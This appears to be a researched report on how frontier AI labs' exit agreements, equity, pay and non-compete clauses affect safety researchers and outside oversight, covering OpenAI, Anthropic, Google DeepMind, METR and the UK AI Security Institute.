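Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that is generally smarter than people), according to *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). He refused to sign the release because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, though he was not yet sure what he would want to say.

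Kokotajlo believed that his refusal would lose him all his equity, which he put at about 85% or more of his family's net worth. The equity was reportedly worth about $1.7 million, and losing it would have left the family with around $300,000. Refusing left him free to give his opinion of OpenAI but not to reveal its secrets, because he was still under the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining.

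Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. After the press reports, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled anyone's vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. But Kokotajlo could not have known this when he refused to sign, and most of the former employees in Vox's account signed. Some of them may have had nothing critical to say, and so gave up little by signing. Others may have had debts, children to support, or more money at stake than he did.

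### The disclosures and Altman's statement

Piper's article appeared on 17 May 2024, three days after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. They had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than humans. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sources close to the company told Piper that, as far as they knew, this was a new policy.

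Altman apologised the next day. He repeated that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and wrote about the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

Vox then published the documents. Altman's signature appeared three times on the signature page of the Aestas agreement, dated April 2023. Jason Kwon, by then the chief strategy officer, had signed an exit letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The release had the name of the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, on it. In a message to staff, Kwon acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and wrote that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered employees' questions at a meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024).

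The signatures do not prove that Altman knew about the provision. It is on page 51 of a dense legal agreement, and chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. It is much harder to believe that OpenAI's management as a whole was unaware of it, since the company was citing the threat in emails to departing employees that spring.

Todor Markov, a former employee, said in a 2025 court declaration that Altman had lied to staff about the agreements (Fortune, 2025). The declaration supported a brief that twelve former employees wanted to submit in Musk's lawsuit. The judge rejected the brief because its factual claims did not help with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage, so she did not rule on whether they were true. Markov had also moved to Anthropic, which gave him an interest in the matter.

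Altman's claim that OpenAI never took back vested equity may well be accurate, as no former employee is known to have lost any this way. The threat could still have worked, because if everyone signed and kept quiet, the company would have had no reason to cancel anyone's equity.

### What OpenAI gave up

On 23 May OpenAI sent former employees a memo promising not to cancel their vested units or enforce the non-disparagement clauses they had signed, CNBC reported. It made an exception for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) therefore described the release as covering a majority of former employees. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

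OpenAI had promised not to cancel units, but it could still keep critics out of tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. The statement did not cover how much they could sell, or whether someone who had refused to sign an exit agreement could sell at all. OpenAI changed the rules on share sales about a month later.

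| OpenAI's power over former employees | What they could lose | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel vested units | The whole holding | OpenAI promised in May not to use it |
| Enforce a lifelong promise not to criticise | The freedom to speak, or the equity if they spoke anyway | OpenAI gave it up in May, except for mutual clauses |
| Exclude them from tender offers or set a lower limit | The chance to turn units into cash | OpenAI announced equal limits in June and admitted competitors' staff |
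| Force them to sell at fair market value | All later growth | OpenAI promised in June not to use it |

Under the new rules, if people wanted to sell more shares than investors wanted to buy, OpenAI would still cut back former employees' sales before those of current employees. CNBC also noted that the company had not clarified whether former employees could join its "donation rounds", in which current staff could give vested equity to charity and receive a tax benefit.

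The reform covered people OpenAI had little reason to favour. Fortune noted that the December 2024 tender offer might allow Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of his colleagues to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the regulator

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of them, including Kokotajlo, came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

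The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account, and that ordinary whistleblower laws do not protect them well enough. Those laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal. They asked companies not to forbid criticism about risks or punish it by interfering with vested financial benefits. This request would have covered excluding people from share sales as well as cancelling their vested equity, while OpenAI had so far given up only cancellation.

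They also wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and independent experts, and a culture in which staff could criticise the company openly as long as they protected trade secrets. Their most contentious request was that companies not punish employees who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. A company that agreed would have to accept, at least in part, an employee's judgement about whether those channels had failed.

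The signatories were a small minority of OpenAI's staff, and their views may not have been typical. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* took the staff revolt of November 2023 as a sign that the vast majority of employees preferred working at a more conventional start-up.

In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate OpenAI's agreements. They complained that OpenAI had required staff to get its consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, and to give up government whistleblower rewards. US securities rules forbid companies from obstructing people who want to report possible violations to the SEC.

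The 2024 release supports only part of this complaint. It barred employees from disclosing confidential information without written consent from the chief operating officer, and that paragraph had no exception for regulators. But elsewhere it allowed them to file complaints with government agencies and take part in investigations. Employees waived "any monetary or other recovery" if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. Another paragraph limited the waiver to money from OpenAI, and the SEC pays its rewards from a government fund, so lawyers could disagree about whether an employee would have lost a reward. An employee reading the release without a lawyer could easily have concluded that they would lose it.

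OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports and that it had already changed its exit papers. The SEC does not usually confirm whether it is investigating a company, and it appears to have announced no penalty in this case.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses. In mid-2024 an online critic wrote that the company had asked at least some departing employees to sign secret ones. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, then acknowledged that Anthropic had routinely put such clauses in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic had been removing the clauses from its standard agreements since 1 June.

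McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity. This matters because an employee who turned down severance lost money the company did not otherwise owe them, while someone who refused OpenAI's release appeared to be giving up pay they had already earned. But both kinds of agreement had a similar effect on outsiders if the former employee could not admit to having signed. McCandlish conceded that some agreements had been unclear about whether signing could be disclosed, and at least one former employee replied that theirs had explicitly required secrecy.

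Anthropic told people who had already signed non-disparagement agreements that they were free to say so, and promised not to enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. OpenAI's release of its former employees was not limited to safety, so a former Anthropic employee who wanted to criticise the company's pay or management had less protection than a released OpenAI employee.

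### The silence of former employees

The secrecy made people look again at those who had left OpenAI earlier and said little about it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, posted online shortly after the May memo, borrowed an idea from internet companies that feared secret government demands for user data. Such a company would state on its website that it had never received a demand, and delete the statement if it did. The post applied the same logic to former OpenAI employees, few of whom had publicly confirmed that they were free to speak. It identified at least twelve who worked on AI policy and six on safety evaluations.

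A former employee who had signed one of the agreements objected that people in these jobs have other reasons to keep quiet. A policy adviser who attacks one company may look partisan, and some policy jobs require people to give up their equity anyway. Most people also don't want to quarrel publicly with a former employer. An evaluator could probably publish an unfavourable test result without breaking the agreement, because doing work that happens to lower a company's value is not the same as disparaging it.

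The last point is less certain than the others. Employees also promised not to "interfere" with OpenAI's relationships with its investors and suppliers, and a cautious evaluator might have worried that a damaging report would count as interference. Even an evaluator who doubted that OpenAI would win might have feared an expensive dispute.

One former employee's silence is weak evidence of whether they signed an exit agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of former employees would criticise OpenAI publicly if they were free to, but only 0.5% would after signing. Then 95% of those who were free and 99.5% of those who had signed would stay silent. Silence from a large group is stronger evidence. If 100 former employees decided independently, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be about 0.6% if they were all free to speak and about 61% if they had all signed. Real colleagues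 influence one another, and many may wait for someone else to go first, so a real group's silence is weaker evidence than these figures suggest.

Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left in the several months up to August 2024. But they left around the time of the memo, so their exits are not evidence of how the agreements affected people who had left years before.

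Former employees' behavior after the memo is better evidence of whether the clause had kept them silent. The journalist who broke the story had been in touch with about half a dozen of them beforehand, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Some former employees spoke up within weeks, most visibly in the "Right to Warn" letter, but most did not, which suggests that the clause was not the main reason for their silence. The comparison is imperfect because former employees had good reason to distrust OpenAI's new promises, and those who still held its equity would lose money if their criticism lowered its value.

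Even if the agreements never changed what anyone in a policy or evaluation job wrote, they created a conflict of interest that readers could not see. Someone who disclosed their OpenAI equity would have seemed candid while hiding that they could lose it by criticising the company.

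## Who earns what: labs, nonprofits, government institutes and universities

A few nonprofits pay safety researchers salaries similar to those at frontier labs, but they don't offer the equity that often makes up most of a lab researcher's pay. Government institutes and universities pay much less than labs, even before counting equity.

The public pay figures for 2025 and 2026 measure different things. Job advertisements usually give a range for base salary, which leaves out equity and bonuses. Company accounts give averages across all employees, from sales staff to senior researchers. Press reports of very large pay packages describe offers made to a few people, some of whom declined.

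### Average pay at OpenAI

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to data it showed investors, reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. That average is about 34 times the inflation-adjusted average at 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, which implies about $44,000 per employee at those companies.

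Part of the gap arises because OpenAI is worth far more than most companies are before they go public. But its stock pay also came to about 46% of revenue in 2025, while the other companies averaged about 6%. OpenAI expected its annual stock pay to grow by about $3 billion a year through 2030, from $6 billion to about $21 billion.

British companies have to publish accounts, so more is known about pay at OpenAI's London office. The UK subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, up from 55 the year before. It recorded £87.4 million in wages and £167.8 million in share-based pay, according to *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026) in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság. That is about £794,000 in wages and £1.5 million in shares per person. The combined average of £2.3 million was more than double the £1.1 million of 2024, according to Eastmoney's *OpenAI英国员工去年人均薪酬逾230万英镑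 近七成为股权奖励* (2026).

The share figure is an accounting expense, not money that anyone received, as Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* points out. Employees could end up with much more or much less, depending on OpenAI's valuation when they sell. The wage figure, about $1.06 million per person, is far above the top salaries OpenAI advertises for researchers in San Francisco, so it probably includes large cash bonuses.

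Averages like these are a poor guide to what a typical employee earns. The London office also has sales, marketing and government affairs staff, who probably earn much less than the people building models, according to Xataka's *OpenAI ha tenido que hacer públicos sus salarios de Reino Unido*. If 200 of OpenAI's 4,000 employees each received $10 million in stock in 2025, they would account for $2 billion of the $6 billion total, and the other 3,800 would average about $1.05 million. If those 200 each received $20 million, the average for the others would fall to about $530,000.

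Base salaries vary less. In US visa applications, OpenAI listed base pay of up to $685,000 for researchers and around $325,000 for some software developers, according to Realtid's *OpenAI:s löner avslöjade*. Neither the applications nor the accounts separate safety staff from other employees.

In December 2025 OpenAI advertised a senior safety job, head of preparedness, at $555,000 a year plus equity (Fortune, 2025). The new head would work on reducing harms from OpenAI's models in areas such as cybersecurity and users' mental health. OpenAI did not publish the amount of equity. An executive would normally get more than the company average of $1.5 million a year in stock, but even the average would make up nearly three-quarters of the new head's total pay.

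### The bidding war of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began offering top researchers and executives at rival companies pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that Meta was offering his staff bonuses of $100 million, although he said nobody had accepted one so far, according to Infobae's *Cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026). Meta did hire more than 20 people from OpenAI, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT.

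The largest offers covered several years, so comparing their totals with annual salaries exaggerates the gap. A $200 million package spread over four years is $50 million a year, which is still more than 30 times the average stock pay at OpenAI.

Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI responded in August with one-off bonuses for some research and engineering staff, a few of whom received millions of dollars. It is not publicly known whether any of them worked on safety.

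In December, OpenAI told staff that it would end its six-month vesting cliff. In *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*, Jacobs describes the cliff as a standard way for Silicon Valley firms to manage the risk of turnover.

A recruit with a $6 million grant that vests monthly over four years earns $125,000 in equity a month. Under the twelve-month cliff that OpenAI had until April 2025, this person would have left with nothing after five or eleven months. With a six-month cliff, they would still get nothing after five months but would keep $1.375 million after eleven. With no cliff, they would also keep $625,000 after five months. Abolishing the six-month cliff therefore helps only people who leave in their first six months, when most of them are still learning how the company works. They lose less money if they object early, but Meta can also hire them away more easily.

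Meta seems to have sped up a competition for researchers that was already under way, so its offers were probably not the only cause of the rise in pay. According to Infobae, top researchers' salaries have risen by 50% since 2022 and in some cases exceed $10 million a year. Much of that period came before Zuckerberg's campaign. OpenAI had also cut its vesting cliff from twelve months to six before the campaign started.

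### Whether safety staff earn less than capabilities staff

Capabilities staff work on making models more powerful. If they earn much more than safety staff at the same lab, a researcher who could do either job gives up income by choosing safety. Job advertisements are the best public evidence on relative pay, although they cover only base salaries.

OpenAI has advertised the same pay range, $295,000 to $445,000, for a safety job and a capabilities job. The safety job, *Researcher, Misalignment Research*, involves building demonstrations and tests of how models could pursue harmful goals. The capabilities job, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, RL/Reasoning*, involves improving models through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Another safety job, *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* (2025), and another capabilities job, *Researcher, Synthetic RL*, also have the same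 range, $310,000 to $460,000.

Three other OpenAI job postings fit no clear pattern. The two safety jobs have the highest and lowest starting salaries of the three. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* pays $380,000 to $500,000, and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* pays $250,000 to $445,000. The capabilities job, *Researcher, Training*, pays $300,000 to $600,000. Its maximum is the highest of the three and is $45,000 more than OpenAI offered its head of preparedness.

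The midpoints of these ranges average about $386,000 for the four safety jobs and $402,000 for the three capabilities jobs, a difference of 4%. Without the training job, the safety jobs would have the higher average, so the difference means very little.

At Anthropic, whether alignment or capabilities jobs have the higher maximum salary has depended on the date. In early 2025 the careers site Taro listed a job in alignment (getting models to behave as people intend) at up to $625,000. At around the same time, Taro's *Research Engineer, Pre-training* gave a maximum of $340,000 for work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. By January 2026 the order had reversed, with a maximum of $340,000 in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and $425,000 in Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pre-training*. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes* advertised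 an even better-paid capabilities job, building environments in which models learn to carry out long tasks.

The pay gap between alignment and pre-training then widened. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) listed a maximum of $500,000, while Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Pretraining* listed a maximum of $850,000. But the maximum for interpretability, a kind of safety work that studies how models work internally, rose from $560,000 in January to $850,000 in the spring. Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* then listed the same range as the pre-training advertisement.

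| Anthropic job | Early to spring 2025 | January 2026 | Spring to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (safety) | $280,000–625,000 | $315,000–340,000 | $350,000–500,000 |
| Interpretability (safety) | No figure | $315,000–560,000 | $350,000–850,000 |
| Pre-training (capabilities) | $315,000–340,000 | $340,000–425,000 | $350,000–850,000 |
| Training environments (capabilities) | No figure | $500,000–850,000 | No figure |

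These are all posted ranges, and they exclude equity. A wide range may just mean that one advertisement covers several levels of seniority. An alignment researcher on $500,000 might therefore earn the same as a pre-training researcher with equal experience, or much less.

The larger problem is that the advertisements omit equity. Two researchers could each earn a salary of $400,000, but if one also received $1 million of stock a year and the other $3 million, their total pay would be $1.4 million and $3.4 million.

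The data don't show whether safety staff earn less overall. At OpenAI, their base salaries look similar to those of capabilities staff, while at Anthropic the maximum salary has recently been lower for alignment than for pre-training. A gap is most likely among the highest-paid staff. Infobae reported that OpenAI reserves its largest packages for researchers who develop its most advanced models. Meta was trying to hire people who could help it build better models.

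### Nonprofits, governments and universities

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own and how well they can evade monitoring, offers some of the best-paid safety jobs outside the labs. In about April 2025 it advertised a research job at $158,000 to $276,000. By March 2026 it was offering research staff $250,000 to $450,000, and was open to paying exceptional people much more. The midpoint rose by about 60%, though the later job included managing other researchers and may have been more senior.

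METR describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. That seems accurate, since the middle of its 2026 range, $350,000, is close to the middle of several OpenAI ranges. But METR has no shares to offer, and an OpenAI researcher with a $370,000 salary and the company's average stock pay would receive $1.87 million a year, more than five times the middle of METR's range.

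Matching the salaries alone is expensive for a nonprofit. $3.5 million pays 16 researchers for a year at the midpoint of the earlier range, and ten at the midpoint of the later one. Smaller groups such as Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they cannot be trusted, compete for the same people.

Governments pay even less. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, advertised most of its technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000. This included a special allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay, as well as a generous pension. OpenAI's London staff earned, on average, more than five times the top of that range in wages alone. According to Eastmoney, in October 2026 Anthropic offered up to £145,000, the same maximum, for a personal assistant to its London executives.

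The institute's US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. Federal rules capped most civil servants' salaries at $195,200 in 2025. That cap is below the minimum of METR's 2026 range and of every lab range discussed above.

Doctoral students, who do much of the safety research at universities, earn the least. The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship paid $37,000 a year in 2025, and the minimum stipend for publicly funded doctoral students in the UK was £20,780 in 2025–26. Professors earn several times as much. Those with tenure are also unlikely to lose their jobs for criticising an AI company, a protection that lab employees lack. However, they usually have much less computing power than a lab and need its permission to examine its unreleased models.

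| Job or group | Date | Pay | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top researchers approached by Meta | Summer 2025 | Hundreds of millions of dollars, rarely $1 billion, over several years | Reported offer |
| All OpenAI staff | 2025 | $1.5 million in stock | Average |
| OpenAI's UK staff | 2025 | £794,000 in wages and £1.5 million in stock | Average from company accounts |
| OpenAI head of preparedness | December 2025 | $555,000 plus equity | Posted salary |
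| OpenAI researcher, model training | November 2026 | $300,000–600,000 plus equity | Posted range |
| OpenAI researcher, agent safety | September 2026 | $380,000–500,000 plus equity | Posted range |
| Anthropic alignment researcher | June 2026 | $350,000–500,000 plus equity | Posted range |
| METR research staff | March 2026 | $250,000–450,000 | Posted range |
| UK AI Security Institute technical staff | 2025 | £65,000–145,000 | Posted range |
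| Most US federal civil servants | 2025 | At most $195,200 | Official pay cap |
| US doctoral student on a national fellowship | 2025 | $37,000 | Official stipend |
| UK doctoral student with public funding | 2025–26 | At least £20,780 | Official minimum |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 2026 | $3,850 a week for about four months | Posted stipend |
| MATS, a training fellowship in AI safety | 2026 | $15,000 for 12 weeks | Posted stipend |

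### How people get in

A doctorate helps but is often not necessary. OpenAI calls one "nice to have" in its advertisement for the misalignment job, and Anthropic tells applicants for alignment work that they need no formal qualifications. However, Anthropic's pre-training team lists a master's degree or doctorate among the qualifications.

Safety teams usually want evidence that someone can do research. For the misalignment job, OpenAI wants at least four years of experience in AI safety, security or a related field, and a strong record of publications, open-source software or important work inside a company. But for the agent safety job, it welcomes strong engineers or quantitative researchers who have never worked on safety.

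Referrals probably matter too. Labs keep much of their research secret, so an applicant who did good work at a rival lab may have no public record of it, but a former colleague can vouch for it.

People without such contacts can make them through training fellowships. MATS pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors for a 12-week project, and in recent rounds it has accepted fewer than one in ten applicants. MATS reports that about 80% of its earlier fellows now work on AI safety. Not all of those careers are due to the programme, since it picks applicants who already want to work in the field and would often have found another way in. Many of the mentors work at frontier labs, so a fellow's reference may come from a colleague of the people deciding whether to hire that fellow.

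The Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to an extended job trial. Fellows work with Anthropic's researchers for about four months and receive a computing budget and a weekly stipend of $3,850, about three times what MATS pays. Over a full year, the stipend would come to about $200,000, slightly more than most US federal employees could earn in 2025. Anthropic has said that over 40% of an early cohort joined the company full-time. The programme trains people who might otherwise never have worked on safety, but it also gives Anthropic the first chance to hire them.

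### Experience that only labs can provide

Labs want some kinds of experience that applicants can get almost nowhere else. OpenAI's model training team looks for people who have contributed to major training runs of large language models, which few companies can afford. Anthropic's training environments team similarly favours industry experience in training or evaluating language models.

Lab experience can also help people get jobs outside the labs. In an advertisement from 2024 or earlier, METR listed time at a frontier lab as a bonus. This makes sense because someone who has worked on a lab's safety tests knows where those tests are weak and which questions to ask. But it also means that people who want a career in independent evaluation may benefit from working for one of the evaluated companies first.

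Some critics of the labs reply that the experience is overrated, because anyone good enough to get a research job at a frontier lab can already do good research elsewhere, and busy labs are poor places to learn. They may be right about the skills, but the credential is no less valuable. An employer that cannot easily judge an applicant's ability may still treat a job at OpenAI or Anthropic as proof of it, just as employers use degrees from famous universities.

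This gives people who have never worked for a lab a material interest in its opinion of them. Suppose that a doctoral student has a 20% chance of a lab job that would pay $4 million more over four years than the alternatives. The student is thinking of publishing an attack on the lab, which would reduce that chance to 15%. The expected cost is

5% × $4 million = $200,000,

or more than five years of the US fellowship stipend. The student owns no shares and has signed nothing. No conflict-of-interest form would normally reveal this interest, since few forms ask where people hope to work next.

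Wanting a job at a lab does not discourage all criticism equally. Finding a serious flaw in a lab's model can make a student a strong candidate, because safety teams hire people to find such flaws. OpenAI wants its misalignment researchers to keep making tests harder until they find breaking points, and Anthropic's examples of typical alignment projects include training models to subvert its safety techniques. A student is more likely to hurt their prospects by arguing that the lab should stop training larger models, or by campaigning for a law that it opposes. The hope of a lab job may therefore do little harm to technical testing but make public debate about whether to build these models more one-sided.

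### Does high pay help or harm oversight?

Labs can defend their pay on the grounds that safety research needs people with other lucrative options. An engineer who could earn $500,000 in finance is more likely to move into safety for a similar salary than for the £145,000 at the top of the UK institute's range. OpenAI is trying to attract such people by dropping any requirement for safety experience from its agent safety job. Paying safety staff much less than capabilities staff would also push people who can do either job towards capabilities.

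High pay can also make people more independent. Fortune (2026) reported that a stock market listing could turn thousands of OpenAI employees into multimillionaires. Someone with $5 million after tax could withdraw 4% a year, or $200,000, which is roughly what the best-paid technical staff at the UK institute earn. That person could afford to resign in protest, take a government job, or work for nothing.

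High pay helps researchers afford to resign, but it also increases what they give up by leaving. A researcher who earns $1.9 million a year at a lab and could earn $350,000 at a nonprofit would lose more than $1.5 million a year by moving, however rich they already are. Someone who mainly wants security may feel free to leave after the first few million, but someone who wants to keep getting richer, or to give more away, never reaches that point. New recruits get little independence from their equity in any case, because about two-thirds of the London staff's pay is in shares that they cannot freely sell, according to Dagens PS.

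The main objection to high lab pay is that it takes people away from the organisations that are supposed to check the labs. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has to recruit on civil service budgets in the same city as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI has about 200 staff in the UK and plans to have more than 500, while Anthropic has leased a London office with room for about 800, according to Eastmoney, though only some of these jobs will be in research and fewer still in safety. An evaluator who moves from the institute to a lab may go on doing similar tests, but the lab's managers then decide what happens to the results, and the public may never see them.

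High pay at labs could expand the field and weaken outside oversight at the same time. In a hypothetical field with 100 safety researchers in labs and 100 outside, suppose higher lab pay attracts 80 newcomers to the labs and draws in 30 of the outside researchers. The field would then have 280 safety researchers, 40% more than before, but only 70 would work outside the labs.

No public data on hiring are good enough to show how large either effect has been. Judging by the pay gaps, the drain is probably more serious for government institutes than for METR, which can at least match lab salaries. Many people accept a large pay cut to work in government, often because they want to influence policy or do not want to help build the models. An institute can do good work with such people, but it will struggle to keep anyone who is supporting a family in London and has an offer from a lab.

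Former lab employees who have already made their money could fill some of the gap, since they can afford to take a government salary. They also know how labs test their models. But many still own shares in the companies they would evaluate, and may not yet be able to sell them.

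## Google DeepMind: shares in a large parent company and non-compete clauses

Staff at Google DeepMind can sell their equity much more easily than staff at a private lab. DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, and its employees receive Alphabet stock. Once a restricted stock unit vests, the holder can usually sell the share within weeks and invest the money outside AI. Employees don't have to wait for a tender offer, and DeepMind cannot stop a critic from selling shares on the stock market.

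### What a delay costs an Alphabet shareholder

Alphabet also owns Google Search, YouTube and a large cloud computing business, so a late AI model hurts only part of its value. Take again the invented researcher with $4 million of equity, $2.5 million of it unvested, and a 10% chance each of causing a delay and of being dismissed. Suppose that a delay lowers the value of a company's AI model business by 5%. If the company sells only AI, its shares fall by 5%. If models make up a fifth of a larger company's value, its shares fall by

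20% × 5% = 1%.

| Researcher's equity | Fall in share price | Equity still held | Expected share-price loss | Expected dismissal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in a company that sells only AI | 5% | $4m | $20,000 | $250,000 |
| Shares in a diversified parent, all kept | 1% | $4m | $4,000 | $250,000 |
| Shares in a diversified parent, sold as they vest | 1% | $2.5m | $2,500 | $250,000 |

The one-fifth figure is a guess. Google also uses Gemini, its main family of models, in Search and its cloud business, so a delay could cost Alphabet more than the lost sales of the model itself. But even if models made up half of Alphabet's value, the expected share-price loss on the full holding would be only $10,000.

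The difference matters mainly to senior people. At a company where models make up a fifth of the value, the hypothetical head of safety's expected loss from a fall in the share price is $500,000 instead of $2.5 million.

A diversified parent company may also have more reason to avoid accidents. Delaying a model's release would mainly hurt Alphabet's model business, but people harmed by a Gemini model could sue for damages that Alphabet would have to pay from the profits of its other businesses.

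Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026, but by August it had missed three release dates, according to *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan thought that Google's chips, cloud business and distribution could make up for a weaker model, and a company that sells only AI has much less to fall back on.

Alphabet stock is unlikely to multiply in value as a young lab's shares might, which is a drawback for Google. In one week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Engineers told Nolan that colleagues were seeking equity in rivals that had not yet gone public. They also blamed aggressive poaching and frustration at falling behind on coding, so equity was probably only part of the reason people left.

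### The attempt to become independent of Google

DeepMind's founders tried to limit Google's control from the start. Around the time of the sale in 2014, the two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind might create, according to 9to5Google. DeepMind never revealed who sat on the board.

DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure like those of nonprofit groups. They worried about a single company controlling such powerful technology, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021). Google ended the talks in 2021. Two years later it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group.

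Independence would have complicated how DeepMind paid its staff. A nonprofit has no shares to give employees, as OpenAI found in its early years. DeepMind could have kept paying them in Alphabet stock, but they would then have had a stake in the company they were supposed to be independent of.

The founders also had a weak bargaining position. DeepMind was a subsidiary, not a charity, so it had no equivalent of the attorneys general who helped OpenAI's nonprofit keep control in 2025.

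DeepMind may be losing what autonomy it had. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, stepped down as chief executive and became chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the lab, reports directly to Google's chief executive. Several engineers told Nolan they feared that the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Kavukcuoglu promised that the mission would not change, but also said that DeepMind must work with "absolute intention and velocity", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

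Google agreed in spring 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work. The online commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that nothing like this would happen. The reported terms of the sale may not have helped him, because they gave an ethics board control over AGI, and Google could say that Gemini is not AGI.

### A year out of the field

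A non-compete clause stops people from working for a competitor for a set period after they leave. Garden leave has a similar effect, but the person is still an employee and serves out a notice period on full salary without working.

In April 2025 former employees said DeepMind was using non-competes to keep British staff, especially those working on Gemini, from joining rivals such as OpenAI for months after they quit. Some senior researchers faced a year of paid garden leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defended its terms as standard. It has not published the terms, so outsiders don't know how many staff they cover or whether Alphabet stock continues to vest during the leave.

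English courts enforce a non-compete only if it goes no further than is reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. The law sets no maximum length and does not require employers to pay people while they wait for the clause to expire, as Goodwin Procter's *UK Non-Competes* (2026) explains. More than five million British workers have such clauses, and most get no pay while they wait, according to The Irish Times' *The career costs of non-competes* (2026). DeepMind's senior researchers were therefore treated better than most of them.

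A California statute from 1872 voids almost any contract that stops someone from practising a lawful trade, whether or not the restriction is reasonable. A DeepMind researcher in California can generally leave for OpenAI at once, while a colleague in London with the same job may have to wait a year.

How much a non-compete costs a researcher depends on the job they are waiting to start. Suppose a London researcher would receive a $400,000 salary and no new stock during a year of garden leave. If a rival lab would have paid $1.9 million in salary and equity that year, the researcher loses $1.5 million by waiting. If a nonprofit evaluator would have paid $350,000, the researcher gains $50,000. Under an unpaid non-compete, the researcher would lose the full $1.9 million or $350,000.

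Paid leave therefore discourages people from joining rival labs but gives them no financial reason to avoid joining an outside evaluator. An evaluator that sells no models might not count as a competitor under a non-compete, depending on the wording. But researchers on garden leave can't take any other job, because they still work for DeepMind.

For an organisation that hires someone from the lab to evaluate models, the greater loss is the recruit's inside knowledge of the lab's tests, which may be out of date after a year if the lab has replaced both the tests and the models. Employees on garden leave still owe their employer loyalty and confidentiality, so someone who resigns over a model may be unable to criticise it openly until long after its release.

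Non-competes also make dismissal more frightening. In the earlier example, a researcher who lost $2.5 million of unvested equity could expect $1.5 million from another lab over the same years, for a net loss of $1 million. If that period is three years and the researcher must spend the first year idle and unpaid, the new grant is worth only $1 million over the remaining two, and the net loss rises to $1.5 million.

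### Reform in Britain

The law had not changed by December 2026, though the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had promised legislation on 9 October. The previous month, 22 technology founders and executives had published a letter against non-competes, long notice periods and garden leave (Koopman, 2026, *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*). The start-up that published it was founded by former DeepMind staff (Сизов, 2026, *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*).

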